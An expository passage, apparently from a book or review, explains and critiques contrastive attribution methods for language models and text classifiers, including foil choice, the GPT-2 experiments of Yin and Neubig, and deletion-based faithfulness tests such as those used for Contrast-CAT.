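The drop from eight words to four is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it may come from stricter instructions and more careful annotators. Both groups had to mark all the relevant words, but the group with a foil also had to mark only words that supported the given occupation and not the other one. Its members had also passed a trial round that excluded people who disagreed with the rest.

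Eberle and colleagues trained small, medium and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. They computed highlights using gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the size of the gradient alone. They used each method to explain both the target's logit and the target's logit minus the foil's. The two kinds of explanation matched people's markings about equally well, differing by at most 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

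This comparison could not have shown that a foil makes a model's highlights shorter, because the researchers took only as many of the model's top-scoring words as people had marked. Comparing the models' scores directly avoids this problem. The table gives the rank correlation between highlights with and without a foil, where 1 means the words are ranked in the same order. The second task was to sort descriptions of animals into eight biological classes.

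| Model family | Occupations | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

Eberle and colleagues conclude that ordinary and contrastive highlights correlate highly. This holds for RoBERTa and less so for GPT-2, but T5's highlights changed considerably. T5 generates the label as text, so the logit for "nurse" is compared with those of thousands of other words. Some parts of a biography may raise the logits of all the occupations together. Those parts would show up in an ordinary highlight, but their effect would cancel out in a contrastive one.

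Agreement with human annotators also measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. No annotator marked a gendered word as a reason for calling someone a nurse or a surgeon, but such words were among the models' five highest-scoring words. In this data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. If a model relies on "she", a faithful highlight will include the word and get a lower agreement score as a result.

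### Why a foil adds nothing when there are two labels

Eberle and colleagues also tested two sentiment tasks whose only labels were "positive" and "negative". On these tasks, RoBERTa's highlights with and without a foil agreed almost perfectly (0.99). The researchers suggest that with two labels, layer-wise relevance propagation already explains one label in contrast to the other. The mathematics supports this and shows that it isn't specific to that method.

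With two labels, the probability of "positive" is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the positive logit minus the negative one. Nothing else about the logits matters. The gradient of p is therefore p × (1 − p) times the gradient of the gap. That factor is the same for every word in the review, so it changes the size of the highlights but not their order. "Why positive?" and "Why positive rather than negative?" have the same answer.

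This settles the question for highlights that explain a probability, but Eberle and colleagues explained logits. Wang and Wang's *Why Not Other Classes?* shows that explaining a single logit can mislead even in a linear classifier. Adding the same amount to every label's weight for a feature changes that feature's highlight for each logit but leaves all the predictions the same.

Ordinary training makes this unlikely to matter with two labels. Let y be 1 if the right answer is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative". The slope of the usual training loss is p − y for the positive logit and −(p − y) for the negative one. Each training step therefore changes the two rows of weights by equal and opposite amounts, and their sum, s, stays at its starting value. It follows that

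positive logit = ½ × (gap + s · h)

The starting weights are normally small random numbers, so the positive logit is close to half the gap, and its highlights come in nearly the same order as the gap's. Wang and Wang prove a related result, that the difference between the two rows plays the same role as the single row of a one-output classifier. The film classifier with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) is possible, but training would rarely produce a network whose two labels share so much.

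### When the choice of foil matters

With three or more labels, a foil can change the order of the words. For gradient times input, the contrastive highlight is simply the target's highlight minus the foil's. Here are some invented scores for Dr Ismaili's biography:

| Word | Dentist | Accountant | Surgeon | Dentist rather than accountant | Dentist rather than surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
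| Oral | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Medical | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Explaining "dentist" against "accountant" ranks the words in the same order as explaining it without a foil, but against "surgeon", "medical" no longer counts as evidence and "surgery" becomes evidence for "surgeon". A foil thus matters most when the same words support both it and the target, which is also when a classifier is likely to confuse the two. Eberle and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in RoBERTa, where contrastive and non-contrastive highlights were more alike when the model's prediction was more certain.

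Evidence shared by two classes can also cancel out in image classifiers. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divided the evidence in a picture among ten automatically extracted visual features. When "beagle" was compared with "English foxhound", several important features raised both logits and largely cancelled out. When it was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed that the classifier confuses with beagles less often, more of the features favoured "beagle" alone. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the features that ranked highest for the contrast changed the logit gap more than removing random ones. The contrastive ranking's advantage over an ordinary ranking was clearest for features that supported the foil.

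Explaining the probability instead of the logit brings in the alternatives automatically. Wang and Wang show that, for gradient methods, the highlight for the target's probability is proportional to

target's highlight − Σ αₛ × (highlight of label s)

where αₛ is label s's share of the probability that doesn't go to the target. If "physician" has 50%, "nurse" 40% and everything else 10%, "nurse" has a weight of 0.8. The result is close to an explanation of why the label is "physician" rather than "nurse", although nobody has named a foil.

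Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed the main results on image classifiers, though their heatmaps looked different from the originals. In one test, they kept only the parts of a bird photograph highlighted as supporting the classifier's second choice. The second choice's share against the first rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the highlights explained the logit, and to 0.76 when they explained the probability. Some of the benefit credited to naming a foil may therefore come from explaining the probability rather than the logit.

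A named foil is still useful when the relevant alternative isn't the runner-up. To investigate mistakes, Jacovi and colleagues use the correct label as the foil. Their classifier predicted "physician" for a medical student whose label in the data was "surgeon". Without a foil, the most influential pair of words was "top medicine", which would suit either job. With "surgeon" as the foil, it was "patients died". This pair is more specific, but a person would be unlikely to give it as a reason, and it may reveal an odd association in the training data. In similar examples from SNLI, one of the contrastive highlights usually matched the ordinary one, so the foil often made no difference there either.

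Eberle and colleagues did not test whether their highlights help readers. They expect contrastive explanations to be more useful in text generation, where an earlier user study favoured them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercises with help from an AI system. Some read why its recommendation was good, and others read why it was better than the choice a typical person would make. The second group improved more at making such decisions on their own. A foil based on people's likely choices also did better than a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant.

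These explanations were sentences about exercise, so the result doesn't transfer directly to highlighted words in a biography, but it does suggest choosing the foil to suit the reader. Someone who expected Dr Ismaili to be a surgeon needs a different highlight from someone who expected an accountant, and each takes only one subtraction to compute.

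## Why one next word rather than another: explaining a language model's choice

An occupation classifier chooses among 27 labels, but a language model chooses each next token from tens of thousands, and almost all of them are possible foils. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) wanted to explain why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

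### Why an ordinary highlight falls on the last word

Gradient times input, applied to the logit for "barking", gives its highest score to "from". This is reasonable, because only an "-ing" word fits after "stop the dog from", so "from" strongly favors "barking" over "bark". But "from" also favors "crying" and "walking". The next word has to fit the text in part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and an ordinary highlight combines the evidence for all of these into one score per word.

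The network's structure may also favour the last word. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) writes the hidden state that produces the next word as the last token's embedding plus everything the layers add to it. The embedding of "from" therefore feeds directly into every logit, while "dog" can affect the prediction only through layers that move information between positions.

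Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit would cancel some of this shared evidence, as it does in classifiers. Nguyen compared highlights for a token's logit and its log-probability, using integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The two rankings of the prompt's words had a correlation of only 0.57. When the explanation names a foil, the choice between logits and log-probabilities no longer matters, because the gap between the two words is the same in both.

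### Three contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing highlighting methods. Let q_t and q_f be the model's scores, such as logits, for the target and the foil. Let xᵢ be the embedding of word i and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to xᵢ.

- Contrastive gradient norm: ‖∇ᵢ(q_t − q_f)‖₁
- Contrastive gradient times input: xᵢ · ∇ᵢ(q_t − q_f)
- Contrastive erasure: [q_t(x) − q_t(x without i)] − [q_f(x) − q_f(x without i)]

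The gradient norm is the same sum of absolute slopes that MiCE uses to pick words. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the target or the foil. Unlike the other two scores, the norm for the gap can't be found by subtracting the foil's highlight from the target's. Suppose a word's slopes are (3, 1) for the target and (1, 3) for the foil. Both have a norm of 4, so subtracting gives 0. But the slopes of the gap are (2, −2), whose norm is 4, so the word does affect the choice.

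Erasure sets a word's embedding to zero and runs the model again. With invented logits, the dog example could look like this:

| Word erased | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Ordinary score for "barking" | Rather than "crying" | Rather than "walking" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| "stop" | 8 | 6 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "dog" | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
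| "from" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5, so its contrastive score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Erasing "from" lowers all three words by 5, so it has the highest ordinary score but a contrastive score of 0. This matches GPT-2's real highlights, in which "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig suggest that crying is not typical of dogs and that walking, unlike barking, has no negative connotations.

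Erasure requires an extra run of the model for every word in the text, while the gradient methods estimate all the effects in one backward pass. But each erasure run produces new logits for the whole vocabulary, so the same runs can be reused for any foil.

### Looking for the grammatical evidence

Nobody can say for certain which word should explain "barking", but grammar gives clearer cases. Yin and Neubig took theirs from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves". They chose sets covering five grammatical phenomena and wrote rules for finding the evidence in each.

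They then checked how high each method ranked the evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. The average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. They tested GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion. Both are small by current standards.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
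| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | | 0.59 | |

Contrast improves the score in every comparison, but most of the gains are small, and contrastive gradient times input does no better than chance on GPT-Neo. A random ranking scores well because the sentences are short. In "This goose isn't bothering Edward", only two words come before the verb, so a random ranking averages 0.75.

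Contrast changed the scores for some kinds of sentence much more than the averages show, in both directions. Yin and Neubig found that, for gradient times input on GPT-2, contrast raised the score from 0.47 to 0.79 in sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51 in sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" (rather than "mice"). The evidence in the second kind of sentence is "this", the last word before the choice, so a rule that always picked the last word would have scored 1. Ordinary highlights tend to favour that word anyway. When an adjective came between "this" and the noun, as in "this upset child", contrast raised the score from 0.35 to 0.45. In most comparisons, the gain from contrast grew with the distance between the evidence and the choice.

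This test assumes that the model relies on the same word as a grammarian would. Contrastive highlights matched the grammatical evidence better than ordinary ones by every measure when GPT-2 favoured the correct form, but neither kind was clearly better when it favoured the wrong one. The second result is little reason to fault the contrastive method, since a faithful explanation of a grammatical mistake might well leave out the word that determines the correct form.

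Ferrando and colleagues found further problems when they repeated the test, and they dropped two of the sets because many of the sentences in them offer two equally good clues. In "Many people have", either "many" or "people" could lead the model to use a plural verb, but under the rules only "people" counts as a clue. They also divided up the logit gap in a different way, using a method they call ALTI-Logit. Because a logit is a weighted sum, everything a layer adds to the last hidden state makes its own contribution to the gap, and ALTI-Logit traces these contributions back to the input words. In their illustration, the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. If "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

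ALTI-Logit's highlights matched the evidence better than those from contrastive gradients or erasure. In one sentence, where the subject "report" requires "has" rather than "have", ALTI-Logit highlighted "report". The three methods from Yin and Neubig all missed it and disagreed with one another, so at least two of them must have been misleading, whichever word GPT-2 relied on.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, treat agreement with grammar as a measure of plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they blanked out the words that an attribution method scored highest and, as in MiCE, had an editor fill the gaps to change the label. A more faithful method should need fewer words replaced. They started with 10% of the words and stopped at 50%, recording 50% if the label still had not changed.

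Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results depended heavily on the model. On film reviews, with one of three editors, contrastive gradient norm needed 33.5% of the words when Gemma-2b was trained specifically for the task, compared with 44.6% for random scores. For the general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%. No method consistently beat random scores when that version sorted news stories by topic. They used every method only in its contrastive form, so their results can't show whether naming a foil made the highlights more faithful.

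### Guessing what GPT-2 will say

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the highlights helped people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with the next word missing and chose which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The test used 20 word pairs. Half were grammatical contrasts, such as "himself" and "herself", and half were words that GPT-2 often confused, such as "wine" and "grape". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 had favoured the wrong word in half of the sentences, so students could not reliably predict its choice from their knowledge of English alone.

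| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations make the model easier to predict. Eberle and colleagues base their hopes for text generation on this user study, but it provides only weak evidence that contrastive explanations help more than ordinary highlights. Each row of percentages is based on 800 judgements, so contrastive gradient times input produced only 13 more correct answers than the ordinary version. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.4 percentage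 points, larger than the difference itself. Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which allows for differences between students and between word pairs, estimates the effect of contrast at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050.

The students rated 65% of the contrastive erasure highlights as useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones, but their accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with the contrastive ones. With every kind of explanation, their accuracy was close to chance when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer most needs an explanation. They did worst on interchangeable pairs such as "son" and "brother", where the sentence often contained nothing that favoured either word.

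### Grouping foils by the evidence against them

The third experiment used highlights to look for categories of words. If the same evidence rules out "she" and "her" when the model chooses "he", perhaps GPT-2 treats the two foils alike.

Yin and Neubig used the ten most frequent words from each of eight parts of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each target, they picked 500 sentences from Wikipedia and computed a highlight for every foil in every sentence. They joined each foil's 500 highlights into one list of numbers, then used k-means clustering to group foils with similar lists. With two kinds of highlight, this came to 800 million explanations, which eight graphics processors computed in about 48 hours.

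Many of the groups look like grammatical categories:

| Target | Some foils in one group | Apparent category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| he | she, her, herself, hers | Feminine pronouns |
| man | fruit, ship, acid, glass, honey | Things that are not alive |
| page | tabs, icons, doors, teeth, suburbs | Plural nouns |
| go | causes, looks, needs, makes, seems | Singular verbs |
| black | white, red, green, brown | Colours |
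| black | Asian, Chinese, English, Italian | Nationalities and regions |

The highlights also suggest what separates the target from each group. In a sentence about general relativity, "relativity" favoured "black" over other colours, presumably because the text was about to mention black holes. When the target was "he" and the foil was a man's name, an earlier mention of that name favoured the pronoun, which makes sense because writers usually switch to a pronoun after naming someone.

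Yin and Neubig compared the groups with each word's nearest neighbours among GPT-2's embeddings. The neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "we", and those of "fruit" include "fruits" and "vegetables". The groups follow grammar more closely than the neighbours do, so Yin and Neubig conclude that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to rule out grammatically similar words.

There is a simpler way to get such groups. If q is a logit, contrastive gradient times input for foil f in a given sentence has the form

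highlight = a − M · w_f

where a is the target's own highlight and w_f is the foil's row of weights in the last layer. M is a table of numbers that depends on the sentence but not on the foil. The difference between the highlights for two foils, f and g, is therefore M · (w_g − w_f). The target has dropped out. It can affect these groups only through the choice of the 500 sentences, so a group of foils for "he" doesn't reveal anything specific to choosing "he". (The gradient norm takes absolute values, so the target does matter there.)

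In effect, k-means groups GPT-2's word vectors after M has stretched some directions and shrunk others. The nearest neighbours come from the same vectors without this rescaling, because GPT-2 uses one set of vectors both to read words and to score them. A list of neighbours also differs from a k-means group, since a word's neighbours can fall in another group. A better control would run k-means on the original vectors, or use a table M from a network with random weights.

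M contains some information about the model, since it stretches the directions in which the words of a sentence can move the prediction. The groups are therefore decent evidence that gender and number are present in GPT-2's word vectors and that context affects the model's choices between words that differ in gender or number. They are weak evidence that GPT-2 sorts words into classes such as "feminine pronouns", because Yin and Neubig print selected groups and some of these are mixed. One of the groups for "his" contains "the", "not", "my", "so", "time" and an opening bracket. One could test whether the model handles feminine pronouns together by replacing a woman's name with a man's and checking whether the pronouns' logits all fall by similar amounts.

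### Finding the wrong word in a realistic failure

The sentences in these experiments are short, and the researchers knew which two words to compare. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests contrastive highlights on failures from four widely used benchmarks. Most of the failures came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The failures on GAIA2, where a model uses simulated apps to carry out long tasks, came from Qwen3-4B. The GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens.

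In this study, the target is the wrong token and the foil is a right one. The target is hard to find because an answer can be hundreds of tokens long. Tan and colleagues define it as the first token at which the answer leaves a correct path. Four larger language models each proposed a candidate, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

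The foil had to produce a correct answer when it replaced the wrong token, called the target. The researchers chose the highest-ranked token that did so from the model's ten most likely tokens at that point. If none did, they searched the top ten of a larger Qwen model, and after that they chose a token by hand. The target's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model gave the target at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

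| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Clean pairs | No valid foil | No clear first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with apps | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

Most failures dropped out because changing a single token could not correct the answer. A small model that gets past one mistake often makes another, and a badly planned program may have no first wrong token. A few more dropped out because the model never stopped writing or because the logit gap was too small. In the remaining cases, changing one token did correct the answer, so they suit this method unusually well.

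The number of cases behind the findings is also unclear. The percentages imply about 145 clean pairs across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but elsewhere Tan and colleagues give that total as 57.

### What the highlights and graphs explained

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, to compute a highlight for each pair's logit gap. Positive scores favour the wrong token and negative scores the right one. If the highlight was unhelpful, they drew an attribution graph, which divides the gap among the hidden states at every layer and shows how much each state passes on to the next.

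Qwen3-0.6B was given a prompt to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas. It wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, though "and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the score was clearly negative. Tan and colleagues call this error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Overweighting an irrelevant token was also common in code and in the long tasks.

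On every benchmark except MATH, the readers thought the highlight alone revealed the failure in most of the clean cases. Two people sorted the cases independently and agreed on only 47% to 71% of them, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases.

The graphs give more detail, but they may not explain more. One prompt told the model to repeat the request word for word and then answer it, with each suggested name in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, Qwen3-0.6B should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the word that began the next sentence of the prompt. The highlight showed that the earlier brackets counted against "First", but not by enough. According to the graph, the brackets' score overtook that of "First" at layer 16, but contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" back above the brackets. This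 locates the mistake but doesn't explain why those layers favoured "First", and nobody changed the layers to see whether the answer would improve.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen models on the IFEval failures. Most of the wrong choices disappeared, and in the corrected cases the scores for the instructions became negative. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But some of the change is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit gap and so must fall somewhere when the gap turns negative. They could have fallen only for the rest of the text, so it is informative that they also fell for the instructions.

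### Why mathematics resisted

In one MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4. The next digit should have been 1, but the model chose 0. A highlight can show that the model used "1.0175" and "20", but both numbers are relevant to the right digit as well as the wrong one. The mistake lies in how the model combined them, which a list of scores for separate words cannot represent.

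The graphs could in principle do better, because the calculation takes place in the hidden states. But Tan and colleagues summed the scores of each state's entries into a single number, so entries that favour 0 cancel those that favour 1, which hides the calculation. They suggest that revealing it would require tracing individual neurons. In another MATH case, the graph showed that the wrong choice depended mostly on the marker at the start of the text and hardly at all on the model's written reasoning. This suggests a built-in preference for the wrong token, but it doesn't reveal where the preference came from.

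### Masking the top-scoring tokens

As a check, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from the four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Wrong token displaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (a similar method) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

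The comparison suggests that both propagation methods find influential tokens faster than plain gradients do. Tan and colleagues also recommend using the highlights to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. That recommendation needs evidence that the model chose the right token after masking, but the test only required it to stop choosing the wrong one. The test also lacked a control with random tokens, so we don't know how easily other damage to the text would have the same effect. The perfect score is another reason for caution, because masking worked in all 60 cases, including those in mathematics, where the highlights often explained nothing. Masking also has more general problems as a test of explanations, and these affect text classifiers too.

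### How far the foil decides the answer

GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" because of "dog", and over "walking" because of "stop". The explanation for choosing it over "bark" would presumably be "from". These explanations don't conflict, because each describes a different gap between two logits.

In one example, a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and then chose "votre", the formal word for "your". Without a foil, the explanation highlighted only English words, which can't explain the formality because English "you" has no formal version. When Yin and Neubig used the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", which are formal and so can explain the choice.

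The result also depends on where in the prompts a researcher takes the contrast. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the hidden states of two prompts, such as "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", and lists the words that the difference favours. At "is", where the prompts lead to different next words, the lists contain cities in one direction ("Tokyo", "London") and currencies in the other ("yen", "dollar"). To find out how the model represents the relation itself, the method compares the prompts at "Japan", where both continue with "is" and the subtraction cancels that shared prediction.

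This freedom makes it easy to try foils until one produces an attractive highlight. Tan and colleagues reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to choose the foil. To test how much the choice mattered, they tried three other foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same, and Tan and colleagues conclude that their findings are stable.

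Some of that overlap is to be expected, because the target never changed and its evidence is part of every comparison. The test also left out the tokens with negative scores, on which the study's main finding depends. These tokens favour the foil, so their scores should change most when the foil does. The diagnosis in the Japan example depends on "commas" failing to count in favour of "and", and the overlap figure doesn't show whether another foil would have led to the same diagnosis.

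## Deleting the highlighted words to test a text classifier's explanation

If the highlighted words led the classifier to choose a label, deleting them should lower its confidence in that label. Most researchers who propose a new highlighting method test it this way. Contrast-CAT, a method for text classifiers, did very well on such tests in 2025, but its results also show how much a good score can depend on the test.

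### Subtracting the hidden states of other reviews

A BERT classifier labels the review "It is very slow." as negative. An older method, AttCAT, scores each word by multiplying its hidden states by the gradient of the label's score. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, report that it failed to pick out "slow". They argue that hidden states contain a lot of information that has nothing to do with the label, and they remove some of it by subtracting the hidden states of other texts. Their method works as follows:

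1. Choose reference texts from the training data for which the classifier's score for the target label is below 0.001. The software stores 30 for each label. For "It is very slow.", they include "It is a whole lot of fun" and "Exhilarating, funny and fun."
2. At each layer, subtract the reference's hidden state, R, from the word's hidden state, A.
3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the target's score with respect to A, entry by entry, and add up the products.
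4. Multiply the sum by the attention the word receives at that layer (a weight for how much the network draws on it), then add up the layers.
5. Repeat this with every reference, which gives up to 30 highlights. Keep those that do best on a small deletion test and average them.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

score of word i = Σ over layers [attention to i × gradient · (Aᵢ − Rᵢ)]

Suppose that "slow" has the hidden state (2, 3) at some layer, the reference has (2, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.4). Before the attention weight is applied, the word would score 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 without the reference. With the reference, it scores 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8, because the first entry is the same in both texts and drops out.

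The references alone determine the foil. With two labels, a text that scores below 0.001 for "negative" has to be positive. With more labels, the references can come from any of the other labels, so the highlight doesn't contrast the target with a particular foil. The formula also pairs words by position. It compares "slow" with "whole" in the first reference only because both are the fourth word. Averaging over many references presumably reduces the effect of such arbitrary pairings.

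### A deletion test on five words

To score a highlight, Han and colleagues remove the top 10% of the words, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and run the classifier on what is left. If p is the target's probability for the full text and p′ its probability afterwards, the two measures are

probability drop = p − p′

log-odds score = log(p′ ÷ p)

averaged over all the texts. (The second is really the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds.) A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 barely registers as a probability drop, but it has the same log-odds score as a fall from 0.90 to 0.09.

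They also run the test in reverse, removing the least relevant words first. A good highlight should then produce a small drop, because the important words stay in the text longest.

In an invented example, a classifier gives "The film is very slow" a 95% probability of being negative, and a highlight ranks the words in the order "slow", "very", "film", "The", "is".

| Order of removal | Text left | p′ | Probability drop | Log-odds score |
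| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first | The film is very | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| | The film is | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.87 |
| | The is | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| | is | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.64 |
| Least relevant first | The film very slow | 0.94 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| | film very slow | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| | very slow | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | slow | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The average drop is 0.50 when the most relevant words are deleted first and 0.02 when the least relevant words are. Reversing the highlight's ranking would swap the two figures.

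### Results on BERT and Llama-2

Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT on four collections of reviews, from Amazon, Yelp and two film datasets. These are averages of their published scores:

| Model | Method | Drop, most relevant first (higher is better) | Log-odds, most relevant first (lower is better) | Drop, least relevant first (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Contrast-CAT | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
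| BERT | TIS | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| BERT | AttCAT | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| BERT | Raw attention | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| BERT | Attention × its gradient | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2 | Contrast-CAT | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2 | AttCAT | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2 | Raw attention | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

TIS, which masks groups of words and records the output, doesn't work on Llama-2. The log-odds formula gives a negative number whenever the probability falls, but the scores are positive, so they must be on a different scale and are useful only for comparison.

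Contrast-CAT has the best averages on both models. On Llama-2, however, raw attention did slightly better on Amazon reviews when the least relevant words were deleted first (0.217 against 0.233).

Attention multiplied by its gradient has the strangest results in the table. Removing the words it ranks highest cuts the probability by only 0.07, while removing those it ranks lowest cuts it by 0.69. Reversing the ranking would swap these scores and almost exactly match Contrast-CAT, without using any reference texts. A reversed sign in the calculation could explain this. On news stories with four topics, the reversed ranking would score 0.38 against Contrast-CAT's 0.43, so the reference texts may be more useful when there are more than two labels.

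Han and colleagues checked whether the choice of references matters. The average drop on BERT was 0.13 with references from the target's own class and 0.52 with random references, about half of which should share the target's label in these datasets. This is good evidence that Contrast-CAT needs references from another class, but it doesn't show that a highlight needs references at all.

### A filter that resembles the test

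In step 5, the software takes each of the 30 or so highlights, deletes the top-scoring words one by one, and records the average fall in the target's probability. It then discards every highlight that scores less than one standard deviation above the mean.

Without this filter, Contrast-CAT's average drop on BERT falls from 0.696 to 0.556. TIS scores 0.534 with no such filter, so the filter accounts for about 0.14 of Contrast-CAT's lead of 0.16. Relaxing the threshold also lowers Contrast-CAT's score, to 0.64 with the threshold at the mean and 0.58 with it one standard deviation below the mean.

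Contrast-CAT uses a deletion test to score about 30 candidate sets of highlights for each text, keeps the best ones, and is then evaluated with a very similar test. Its final score is therefore not independent evidence that the highlights are faithful, and the comparison with rival methods is unfair unless they can also choose among 30 candidates. Filtering this way would be a sensible way to find faithful highlights if deletion tests measured faithfulness well, but it also favours highlights that score well because of any flaw in the test.

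### Sentences with holes in them

Deleting "slow" from "The film is very slow" leaves a broken sentence that a reviewer wouldn't write. If the probability of "negative" then falls from 0.95 to 0.45, the classifier may have lost the evidence in "slow", or its output may be erratic because the sentence is broken. Comparing two methods that delete the same number of words partly cancels out this problem, but one method can still score better by choosing the words whose deletion most disrupts the sentence.

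In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) replaced every token in a text with the mask token, which leaves no information except the text's length. On this input, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary training did worse than always predicting the most common label would.

One earlier remedy was to delete the highlighted words from the training data too and retrain the classifier. This takes a lot of compute, and it tests a different classifier from the one that produced the highlights. The deletions can also reveal the correct label, because the highlights depend on it. Another option is to fill the gaps with fluent text, as counterfactual editors do, but the new words add evidence that wasn't in the original text.

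Madsen and colleagues instead trained the classifier to handle missing words. In each training batch, they left half the texts intact and masked a random share of the words in the others, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on intact texts. They also used a statistical test to compare the network's hidden states for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. They generally found nothing unusual, although such a test cannot prove that an input resembles the training data.

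They then mask the most relevant words, recompute the highlight on what remains, and repeat. Recomputing matters in a review like "a warm, funny, engaging film", where each adjective becomes more important once the others have gone. The score is the area between the accuracy curve for this procedure and the curve for random masking. These are results for sentences from film reviews:

| Method | Score (0 is random masking) |
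| --- | --- |
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 |
| Mask each word separately | 51.6 |
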